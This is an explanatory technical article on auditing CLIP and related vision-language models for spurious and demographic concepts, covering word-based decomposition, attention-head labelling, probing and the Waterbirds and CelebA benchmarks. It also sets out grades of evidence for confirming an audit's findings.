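# Auditing vision-language models for spurious and demographic concepts with concept explanations

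## What a concept audit is and what would confirm its findings

A concept audit is an attempt to identify which properties of an image a model's answers depend on, in terms a person can name, such as water, a printed logo or a woman's face. The models here are vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Auditors usually look for *spurious concepts*, which predict the right label in a particular dataset but are irrelevant to the task, or *demographic concepts*, which are properties of a depicted person such as gender, race or age. Sometimes a concept is both. For example, if most of the blond people in a set of portraits are women, gender predicts hair colour in that set.

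The background in a bird photo is a standard example of a spurious concept. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, can sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports its accuracy on composite images, in which a bird cut from one photo is pasted onto the background of another. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water backgrounds and 70.1% on land. The drop was smaller for landbirds, from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

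A gull in a bamboo forest is still a gull, so the background is affecting CLIP's output when it should not. But the four numbers don't show which part of CLIP encodes the background, and someone had to suspect that the background mattered before building the images. *Concept explanations*, which describe what a model encodes or uses in terms of nameable properties, ought to help with both problems.

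### How CLIP scores an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and the two kinds of embedding live in the same space. A training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768), compares every image with every text, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairings score high and the N² − N false ones score low. The score is the cosine similarity

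sim(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x is the image embedding, t the text embedding, x · t the sum of the products of their entries, and ‖x‖ the length of x. It runs from −1 to 1.

This training objective does not distinguish an object from its surroundings. If most captions about gulls accompany pictures that include the sea, the sea is evidence for a gull caption, and a model that uses it does better in training.

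In *zero-shot classification* the user writes a short description of each class, say "A photo of a waterbird", and CLIP picks the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the image's. A scaling factor and a softmax turn the similarities into probabilities. The best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday object categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. Accuracy depends on how the descriptions, or prompts, are worded. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and putting class names into a sentence raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. An audit of zero-shot CLIP therefore tests the model with a particular set of prompts.

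Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how a background can change the label. Suppose the first entry is large for a seabird's shape, and the second is positive for forest and negative for sea. Suppose also that the text "waterbird" has the embedding (0.8, −0.6) and "landbird" has (−0.6, 0.8), so both text embeddings partly encode scenery. An image of a gull in a forest has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. Its similarity to "waterbird" is (3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0, and its similarity to "landbird" is (−3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.28, so CLIP labels it "landbird". The same gull over the sea has the embedding (3, −4) and scores 0.96 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird", so CLIP labels it correctly.

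A *linear probe* is the other common way of getting labels out of CLIP. It is a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's embeddings of labelled images. Radford and colleagues note that the zero-shot classifier is also linear, but its weights come from text. Probes with full training data usually beat zero-shot classification, by 10 to 25 points on most of their datasets. Probes can also learn spurious correlations from the labelled images. If every duck in the training set sits on a lake, for example, a probe can use the lake to identify the duck. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers derived from text were more robust to such correlations than probes, and its audit of a skin-lesion probe found that the probe relied on image backgrounds.

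Larger systems also use CLIP to process images. A *multimodal assistant* connects an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that answers questions about images in text. The embedding is then only an early step, so a concept clearly present in it may not affect the answer.

### Breaking an embedding into parts with names

One way to interpret an image embedding is to approximate it as a weighted sum of word embeddings. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) do this with a vocabulary of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions, typically using 10 to 30 of them per image. They allow only positive weights because, they argue, a negative weight on a concept such as "tiger" has little meaning. The sum preserves most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but reproduces the embedding itself less well,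 so the words don't capture some of what CLIP encodes.

A second approach labels parts of the network. Many versions of CLIP use an image encoder that cuts the picture into patches and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains parallel units, called *attention heads*, which add their outputs to a running representation. The final embedding is therefore largely a sum of contributions, and one can check which texts each contribution resembles. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, built an algorithm that searches a large pool of descriptions for those along which a head's output varies most. For one head, the descriptions included the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro, and they labeled it "Geo-locations". The method covers only direct contributions to the embedding, so it misses any effect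 a head has through later layers.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) do without a list of words at the start. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ Σ aᵢvᵢ + b

Here each vᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active in this image, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error under a constraint that keeps almost all the aᵢ at zero. Dreyer and colleagues used 30,000 features and let at most 64 be active at a time. The main advantage of such a dictionary is that it can contain things no auditor would have put on a list, but its features have no names. To name a feature, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate it most, average their embeddings in another CLIP-style model, and take the closest label from a list, so a feature for something not on the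 list gets a wrong name.

An *attribution* scores how much a feature contributes to an answer, which is separate from what the feature encodes. In the toy example, the forest feature has activation 4. Setting it to zero changes the gull's embedding to (3, 0), lowers its similarity to "landbird" from 0.28 to −0.6, and flips the label to "waterbird". The forest feature thus contributed 0.88 to the landbird score. Rerunning the model for every feature in every image is slow, so Dreyer and colleagues estimate the contribution by multiplying the activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. For the gull, the estimate is 0.46, about half the true value, because cosine similarity is not a linear function of the activation. The estimate is good for ranking candidates but needs checking afterwards.

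Attribution can also be applied to the image itself. A heatmap marks the regions that raised a score, and a person then names them. The right name can be unclear, since a bright patch over a lake could mean "water", "blue" or "horizon". Gandelsman and colleagues add that heatmaps cannot show the effect of properties with no particular location, such as an object's size or shape.

### Data, encoding and dependence

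Reports of such findings often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a dataset contains a correlation, that a model encodes a concept, and that the model's output depends on the concept.

Bhalla and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to find that "woman" and "swimwear" are correlated in CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images. Their claim is about the photographs, and a model trained on them may or may not learn the correlation.

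Evidence for the second claim often comes from a *probing classifier*, a small model (such as a linear probe) trained to predict a concept from another model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the original model may not use it. Early work largely took that use for granted, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small counterexample, a network that takes three numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units that compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output depends only on the second unit. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet overwriting that unit with any value would leave the output at 9.

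In trained networks too, a probe can recover information that the network does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. A linear probe on BERT's activations was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. After they erased the directions that carried this information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much erasing the property reduced BERT's performance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gave a language model a task for which it could not use a certain property, and probes still recovered that property. One reason, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions, is that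 activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later processing does not use. Most of these results are about language models, but the argument does not depend on the input being text.

A model can also depend on a concept that has no correlation with the label in the test data. The bird composites that CLIP got wrong come from a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on the benchmark either, so its dependence on scenery came from elsewhere, presumably from web captions. An auditor who inspected only the test images would have found nothing wrong.

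### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two benchmarks recur in this work, Waterbirds and CelebA, and both take their usual form from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appears on its matching background. CelebA is a large set of celebrity portraits, which Sagawa and colleagues turned into a test of whether a model can tell blond hair from dark without relying on gender. The correlation between hair color and gender was already present in the portraits.

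Two labels and two cue values make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Label | waterbird or landbird | blond or dark hair |
| Cue | water or land background | gender |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
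| Smallest group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men |
| Average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% |

On CelebA, the classifier's accuracy is below 50% on its worst group, which can't be seen from its average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight the Waterbirds average by each group's share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up just over 1%. A model could therefore misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

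Neither benchmark is precise. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so one image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Waterbirds contains labelling errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results on a corrected version.

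### Five grades of confirmation

Suppose an audit of a bird classifier returns a feature labeled "forest". How much this establishes depends on what the auditors did next, and it helps to distinguish five grades of confirmation.

The weakest grade is *named only*, which means that a method has only attached a word to a component, a direction or a region. This shows that the word fits the images or texts the method used for naming. The word may still be wrong, and the component may have no effect on the output, like the first unit in the little network. A high estimated attribution makes a finding more interesting but doesn't raise its grade, because nobody has yet changed anything and checked the output.

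A finding is *seen in the data* when someone has counted how often the concept appears in the images and found, for example, that forests appear more often behind landbirds. This confirms the first of the three claims and makes the finding plausible as a shortcut, but the model could still ignore forests entirely.

In an *internal test*, the auditor removes the component, which is called *ablation*, and checks whether predictions change. The auditor can set the component to zero or, in *mean ablation*, to its average over many images, which keeps the embedding closer to its normal range. If predictions change, the output depends on the component, but the component may carry more than the concept in its label. Breaking almost anything in a network also changes its output, so Elazar and colleagues compared erasing a property with removing the same number of random directions. Erasing fine-grained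 part-of-speech information from BERT cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while random removal cut it only to 56.5%, so the property itself seems to matter. For grammatical dependency labels, accuracy was 7.1% after erasure and 12.3% after random removal. Elazar and colleagues still count that property as important, but the evidence looks weak because removing 738 directions would badly damage almost any model.

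An *input test* changes the concept in the image and leaves the model alone. There are several ways to do it:

- Pasting the object onto new scenery, as in Waterbirds.
- Masking. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the object and put it on plain grey.
- Generating backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places 33 kinds of object, from chimpanzees to dishwashers, in water, snow, forest, desert and indoor settings.
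- Choosing real photographs. The CounterAnimal dataset, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, sets animals in their common surroundings against the same animals in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collects real images that show the spurious feature, on which a sound classifier should give the associated class a low probability.

An input test directly checks whether a model depends on a concept, whichever component is responsible. Its weakness is that more than the concept may change. An object cut out and placed on a grey background resembles little that a model saw in training, and a polar bear on grass may be in a zoo, at a different distance from the camera and in different light. A successful input test also doesn't show whether the "forest" feature carried the information about the forest. That calls for an internal test as well, and a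 single finding can pass both.

The last grade is *repair*: a correction based on the finding helps on images where the cue no longer predicts the label. For example, suppressing the "forest" feature should make the classifier label more waterbirds on land correctly. This is the most useful result an audit can have, and it rules out many errors, since suppressing an irrelevant feature would be unlikely to help on those images in particular. It is weaker evidence that the concept has the right *name*. Sagawa and colleagues tried a training method that minimises error on the worst-off group, which needs group labels. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7% when they defined the groups by hair colour and gender. When they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, it still reached 78.9%. Vitry and colleagues found something similar when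 they suppressed the concepts that their method ranked highest. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA improved by up to 10.4 points, yet none of those concepts correlated with the annotated gender above 0.4 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so "gender" only roughly describes what the classifier was relying on.

A repair can also fix fewer cases than it appears to. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* changed which species made up the minority group in Waterbirds and retested several training methods. One method had scored slightly higher than the paper's own on the original test set, but it lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy after the change.

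### Known and discovered shortcuts

Whatever grade a finding reaches, a second question is whether people already knew of the shortcut. Everyone who runs an audit on Waterbirds knows that the shortcut is the background. Knowing the answer helps in scoring a method, as it does in tests where researchers plant a shortcut on purpose, but it also makes the results too easy to interpret, because someone who looks through 30,000 features hoping for a forest will probably find one.

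Outside the benchmarks, an auditor has no known shortcuts to check findings against. Vitry and colleagues, who call this the discovery problem, point out that most methods for removing a bias assume someone has already identified it, while people with a finished model and some test images often don't know what to look for. Their method uses class labels but no background or gender labels, and it ranks concepts by how they respond when the model's mistakes are corrected. On Waterbirds it recovers concepts dominated by background and improves worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points. This is better evidence that a method can discover biases than finding a cue named in advance would be. Still, Sagawa and colleagues had put that shortcut in the dataset seven years earlier, so the researchers could check each candidate against the known answer. When nobody has described a shortcut before, the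 only check is a further test on the model or the images, so confidence in the finding depends entirely on the grade of confirmation.

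## Word-based decomposition of CLIP embeddings: gendered clothing in CIFAR-100

Bhalla and colleagues' method, SpLiCE, rewrites CLIP embeddings as weighted sums of words. They used it to compare the "man" and "woman" classes in CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset with no deliberately planted shortcut, and found that swimwear and underwear appear mostly with women.

### How SpLiCE turns an image into words

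The vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of image-text pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues removed not-safe-for-work captions, pruned near-duplicates (words with a cosine similarity above 0.9), and kept the most frequent of the rest. They also dropped any two-word phrase whose embedding was close to the average of its two words. The vocabulary doesn't depend on the task, so the same words can be used to describe images of birds and faces.

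Word embeddings can't simply be added up to make an image embedding, because images and texts occupy different regions of the shared space. In a set of captioned photographs, two images or two captions had an average similarity of around 0.3, while an image and a caption averaged close to zero. SpLiCE closes this gap by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescaling everything to length 1. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding to check what the subtraction removes. The resulting words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", so the subtraction seems to remove little more than the fact that the input is a photo.

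The last step is a regression. Let z be the centred image embedding, C the matrix whose columns are the centred word vectors, and w the list of weights, none of them negative. SpLiCE finds the w that minimises

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the sum of words and the image. The second is proportional to the sum of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. When λ is around 0.2 to 0.3, usually 5 to 20 words have nonzero weights.

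The penalty can leave a word with no weight when a similar word matches the image better. Suppose λ is 0.25, an image has a similarity of 0.6 to "swimwear" and 0.5 to "bikini", and the two words have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. On its own, "swimwear" gets a weight of 0.6 − λ = 0.35. After subtracting its contribution, the image's remaining similarity to "bikini" is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.22. This is below λ, so "bikini" gets no weight, even in a photo of a bikini. An auditor who counts single words can therefore miss a concept, so counting groups of related words is safer.

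### "Woman" and "swimwear"

To describe a whole class, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed every image in it and combined the weights. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for "woman". For "man", the only clothing words in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". As a group, "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" were much more likely to be active for women than for men.

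They also looked at the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 labelled "woman", or about 12%, show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They give no matching count for "man", so the comparison between the sexes still depends on SpLiCE's weights.

Checking the photos matters because the weights reflect CLIP's associations as well as what the photos contain. For ImageNet's kimono class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every image showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. For ImageNet's monarch butterfly class, "lilac flowers" ranked high, and nearly half of the validation images do contain purple flowers. The researchers also report that "desert" has more weight for camels than for kangaroos in CIFAR-100, but they give no count of the images that show deserts.

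This analysis doesn't involve a classifier. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that SpLiCE is mainly a way to interpret CLIP and doesn't train a classifier on its word weights. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100 would also have to recognise the hundreds of women in other clothes, and after learning from them it might not need swimwear as a cue. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test this, which would require a classifier and pictures of men in swimming trunks.

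### Deleting words from an embedding

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether deleting a word removes the information it names. SpLiCE can turn its word weights back into an embedding, so they could set a word's weight to zero and classify the image from the edited embedding. On the CelebA portraits, they deleted "glasses" and "eyewear". Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for detecting glasses and from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. With linear probes on the word weights, it fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender.

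This tests the editing tool, since glasses are a legitimate cue for whether someone is wearing glasses, and nobody had claimed that the gender classifier relied on them. The result shows that the words carry much of the information they name and that deleting them does limited damage elsewhere, though the four-point drop on gender is not negligible.

The experiment on Waterbirds does concern a spurious concept. Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell waterbirds from landbirds, then deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". They report accuracy for two groups:

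| | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Probe after deleting land words | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The edit raised accuracy where the background misleads and barely lowered it where it doesn't, so it counts as a repair. But the table leaves out both groups on water. One of them, landbirds on water, also has a misleading background, and the edit didn't remove words for water. If the probe's accuracy on that group was below 0.60, the true worst-group accuracy after the edit is lower than the table suggests. The experiment also lacks a comparison with deleting the same number of unrelated words.

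Bhalla and colleagues knew in advance which background to remove, but an auditor who didn't know might have identified it with SpLiCE. "Bamboo" had the highest average weight of any concept for landbirds in the training set, at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced, its average weight was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds.

### What the words leave out

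After the edit, the probe still misclassified 40% of waterbirds on land, possibly because the deleted words covered only part of what CLIP encodes about the background.

SpLiCE's sums of word vectors were often no closer to the original embeddings in cosine similarity than sums built from 15,000 random vectors. But they classified images far better than that would suggest. Zero-shot accuracy was 0.66 against CLIP's 0.67 on a scene benchmark and 0.86 against 0.90 on an object benchmark, though it dropped from 0.92 to 0.83 on a third. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning in an embedding and leave out non-semantic noise.

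An audit can't rely on that conclusion. Good accuracy shows that the lost information is mostly unnecessary for naming the object, but it could still include shortcuts, which are by definition unnecessary for that task. Some of the lost information was also clearly meaningful. ImageNet has many animal classes, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

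Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error from using a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a set of embeddings is built from some true concepts, and the best combinations of word vectors miss those concepts by at least a distance δ. Then the error is at least σδ, where σ is roughly how much the least-used true concept contributes to the images. The theorem allows any number of words with any weights, positive or negative. For SpLiCE, δ and therefore the bound are almost certainly zero, because 15,000 word vectors should span a 512-dimensional space. SpLiCE's practical limitation is that it can use only a few positive weights, which also makes its output readable.

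Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, attribute this problem to the different geometries of image and text embeddings, which centring evidently doesn't fully reconcile. Their method, GRACE, learns to preserve the similarities between images rather than reproduce each embedding exactly, so two images that are close in CLIP's space stay close after they are decomposed into words.

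A cue with no word in the vocabulary is harder to detect, since no weight can reveal it. A camera's colour cast or a compression artefact, for example, might be hard to express in two words. Filtering the captions that supply the vocabulary can also leave gaps. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports that some directions in CLIP's weights encode nudity and violence, and that SpLiCE's English-only vocabulary reconstructs such directions less well than ConceptNet, a larger multilingual one. In the CIFAR-100 audit, some of the women were partly undressed, and a vocabulary from filtered captions is likely to describe that only through related words such as "bra".

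Zhao and colleagues avoid the fixed vocabulary by learning the concepts first and naming them afterwards. They stack the embeddings of many images into a matrix, find its main directions of variation, and rotate those directions until each image depends strongly on only a few. They then name the directions from a pool of text descriptions. To check that there is structure to find, they randomly rotate each image's coordinates and compare the result with the original. Embeddings of ImageNet photos differed clearly from their randomly rotated versions, while embeddings of pure noise images did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81). This check guards against finding concepts in noise, but a real direction can still get the wrong name.

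Removing the background concepts from a set of 50 learned concepts raised CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 gave 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the removal. Bhalla and colleagues' probe experiment lacks this useful control. But as before, finding the background concepts required knowing the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues wrote descriptions that combined birds with backgrounds, then picked the concepts whose best-matching descriptions shared a background but differed in the bird.

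The CelebA experiment treated eyeglasses as the spurious cue for hair colour, where most work uses gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but simply rebuilding the embeddings accounted for 0.7 of those 0.9 points. Removing eyeglasses therefore added only 0.2 points, as one would expect if CLIP barely relied on them for hair colour.

### Background information in scores for wings and beaks

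Deleting a word also fails if the other words carry the same information. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, tested this on *concept bottleneck models*, which score an image on a list of concepts and then predict the label from those scores alone. They used 112 concepts about birds' appearance, such as black wings or a cone-shaped bill, and none about scenery. They then trained a classifier to predict from the scores whether a Waterbirds image had a land or water background.

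If the scores described only the bird, that classifier's accuracy should have been close to chance (50%). It reached 72.8% with CLIP's scores, 53.0% with scores from a model trained on human annotations of the same 112 concepts, and 90.1% with the features of a standard ResNet-50. So CLIP's 112 scores jointly depend in part on what is behind the bird, and the individual score for "black wings" may too.

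Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. CLIP may have learned to associate parts of waterbirds with the sea, since they appear together in its training data. Or the difference may come from the format, because CLIP's scores are continuous while the annotation-based model uses yes-or-no concepts, which can carry less unintended information. The experiment changes both the source of the concepts and their format, so it can't separate the two explanations. Rounding CLIP's scores to yes or no would have helped distinguish them.

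In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the problem lies in the scores themselves. They took concepts closely tied to a class, such as a part of a particular bird, and compared images of that class in which the part was visible with images in which it wasn't. On bird photos, the average score was 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it. Images of a different class, also without the part, averaged 12.73. The score depended mostly on the kind of bird and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. Images without the part scored higher in half of the bird comparisons, and in 40% of those on both ImageNet and a set of monuments.

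Ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named for. It proposes measuring this by training two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concept annotations and the other from the model's scores. If the second classifier predicts the label better, the scores must contain information besides the concepts.

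In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) accept the entanglement and use it in their model. In their example, CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, and "tail" is active even for photos that show only a cat's face. Their model merges such concepts into a few groups. A group's score is a weighted average of its concepts' individual scores and the minimum and maximum of each pair of scores, so deleting a concept also requires deleting every pair that includes it. When they deleted the known background concepts from a trained model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, with a spread of about ten points either way. On CelebA, deleting the gender concepts raised it from 23.9% to 37.8%, again with a wide spread.

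They also trained a Waterbirds model without the background concepts. Its accuracy was 88.4% on average but only 60.3% on the worst group. Leakage through the remaining concepts would produce such a gap, but the scarcity of waterbirds on land in the training set could also contribute.

These experiments used CLIP's raw similarity scores. SpLiCE's regression makes words compete, which may reduce the leakage, but it is not known by how much. This uncertainty affects how one would follow up the CIFAR-100 audit, whose finding is graded *seen in the data*. Suppose someone trained a classifier on the "man" and "woman" images, deleted the words "swimwear" and "bra", and saw no change in its predictions. The classifier might not depend on swimwear, or the information might remain in "beach" or "summer". Changing the clothes in the pictures would avoid that ambiguity.

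## Background reliance in zero-shot CLIP: labelled attention heads and masked image regions

Bhalla and colleagues deleted "forest" from CLIP's final embedding, which doesn't show where in the network the background information entered. An auditor can also split the embedding into the contributions of different parts of the image encoder, then remove the contributions that seem to encode the background. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds.

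### How attention heads add up to an embedding

Their image encoders are vision transformers, which process an image as patches. One extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has an attention step and a small network called an MLP, and both add their output to the class token, so the final embedding is a sum:

embedding = starting value + Σ attention outputs + Σ MLP outputs

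Each attention output is itself a sum over heads. In layer l, head h gives every patch i a weight αᵢ, with all its weights adding up to 1, and contributes

c(l, h) = Σᵢ αᵢ P W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the patch's current vector, W is a matrix the head has learned, and P is the matrix that maps the encoder's output into the space shared with text. (A normalisation step before P rescales everything by an amount that differs between images. Gandelsman and colleagues compute it for each image and build it into the sum.)

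Each head's contribution is a vector in the shared space, so its dot product with the text embedding of "waterbird" is the amount that head added to the waterbird score, before dividing by the image embedding's length, which is the same for every class.

Most parts of the encoder contribute little directly to its output. Replacing all the MLP contributions in ViT-L, the middle of the three model sizes studied, with their averages over many images lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also had little effect, which leaves 64 heads in ViT-L to explain.

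### Labelling a head with TextSpan

TextSpan, their labelling algorithm, takes a head's contributions for many images and a pool of candidate descriptions. The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,498 general image descriptions, and asked for more of certain kinds, such as colours and letters, after seeing early results. TextSpan computes the dot product of each description with each contribution and keeps the description whose dot products vary most across images. To avoid filling the list with near-synonyms, it then subtracts the component along that description from all the contributions and all the other descriptions, and repeats the process.

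As a small example, suppose a head's contributions have two entries, and four photos give these values:

- a desert coast: (2, 1)
- a forested coast: (−2, 1)
- an inland desert: (2, −1)
- an inland forest: (−2, −1)

The pool contains "photo taken in a desert" with the embedding (1, 0), "photo taken by the sea" with (0.6, 0.8), and "an image with dogs" with (0.1, 0.2). The dog embedding is short because TextSpan only uses the part of it that overlaps with this head's output. The dot products for "desert" are 2, −2, 2 and −2, which have a variance of 4. The variance is 2.08 for "sea" and 0.08 for "dogs", so "desert" becomes the first label. After the subtraction, only the second entry of each vector is left. "Sea" now has a variance of 0.64 and "dogs" has 0.04, so "sea" becomes the second label. A person reading the two labels would call this a location head.

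Suppose a photo shows a gull in the inland forest, the "waterbird" embedding minus the "landbird" embedding is (0, 0.8), and the rest of the network contributes 0.5 towards "waterbird". The location head adds −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, so the total is −0.3 and CLIP classifies the gull as a landbird. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution with its average over the four photos, (0, 0). The total is then 0.5, so CLIP classifies the gull as a waterbird.

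Real heads need more labels than this. When each head in the last four attention layers was limited to 60 descriptions and everything outside those layers was replaced with averages, ViT-L still reached 72.77% on ImageNet, so the descriptions cover most of what the late heads contribute to classification. Someone still has to summarise each list. The top labels for head 13 in layer 22 include Thailand, the Netherlands and Spain, and those for head 2 in the same layer include a park, a home interior and a subway station. Both are easy to classify as location heads. Head 1 in layer 20 is harder to classify because its labels include the Seychelles, Saudi Arabia, "muted urban tones" and "man-made pattern".

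### Removing the location heads

For the Waterbirds test, Gandelsman and colleagues read the labels, assigned each head a role, and ablated every head they marked as "geolocation" or "image-location". They don't list these heads. Their text describes mean ablation, but one table caption describes setting the heads' contributions to zero. The table below gives zero-shot accuracy in percent before and after the ablation for the three model sizes, smallest first.

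| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases where the background misleads and fell in four of the six where it helps. Removing a background cue should have roughly this effect.

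The edit made ViT-H less dependent on the background. The gap between its accuracy on waterbirds on water and on land shrank from 32.6 points to 19.0, and the same gap for landbirds shrank from 25.4 to 10.1. Accuracy on its worst group, waterbirds on land, rose by only 6.1 points, but ViT-H also mislabels many waterbirds as landbirds on both backgrounds, which lowers worst-group accuracy too.

The control was the best result from five runs, each ablating ten random heads. It raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 57.7%, so a lucky choice of heads can add ten points without any labels. Ablating the location heads added 25.2 points on ViT-L and beat the best random choice by 5 to 6 points on the other two models. The paper doesn't give the number of location heads, which makes the comparison harder to interpret because ablating more heads could have a larger effect whatever they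 encode.

The researchers also knew about the background problem before they started. TextSpan had found heads for colours, textures, letters and counting too, and those labels don't show which heads affect the choice between two kinds of bird. Someone unaware of the problem would have had to try removing the heads for one role after another, and would have needed images sorted by background to notice that removing the location heads helped.

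### Finding heads from CLIP's mistakes

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) selects heads without anyone reading the heads' labels. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, takes images whose background suggests the wrong bird and compares those CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. For each image, it finds the head that contributed most to the choice between the two classes. Suppose head A contributed most in 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and head B in 10% and 50%. Then head A probably carries the misleading cue, and head B probably carries information about the bird.

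This removes the need to interpret lists of descriptions, but the auditor must still know the shortcut to pick the images. When Yeo and colleagues selected heads for ViT-B using all the validation images, the method mixed up the two kinds of head, and the corrected model's worst-group accuracy was 15% instead of 73.3%. They also showed that CLIP's predictions of the background can replace human annotations, with some loss of performance for ViT-B and none for the larger models, though someone must still choose the background as the attribute to predict.

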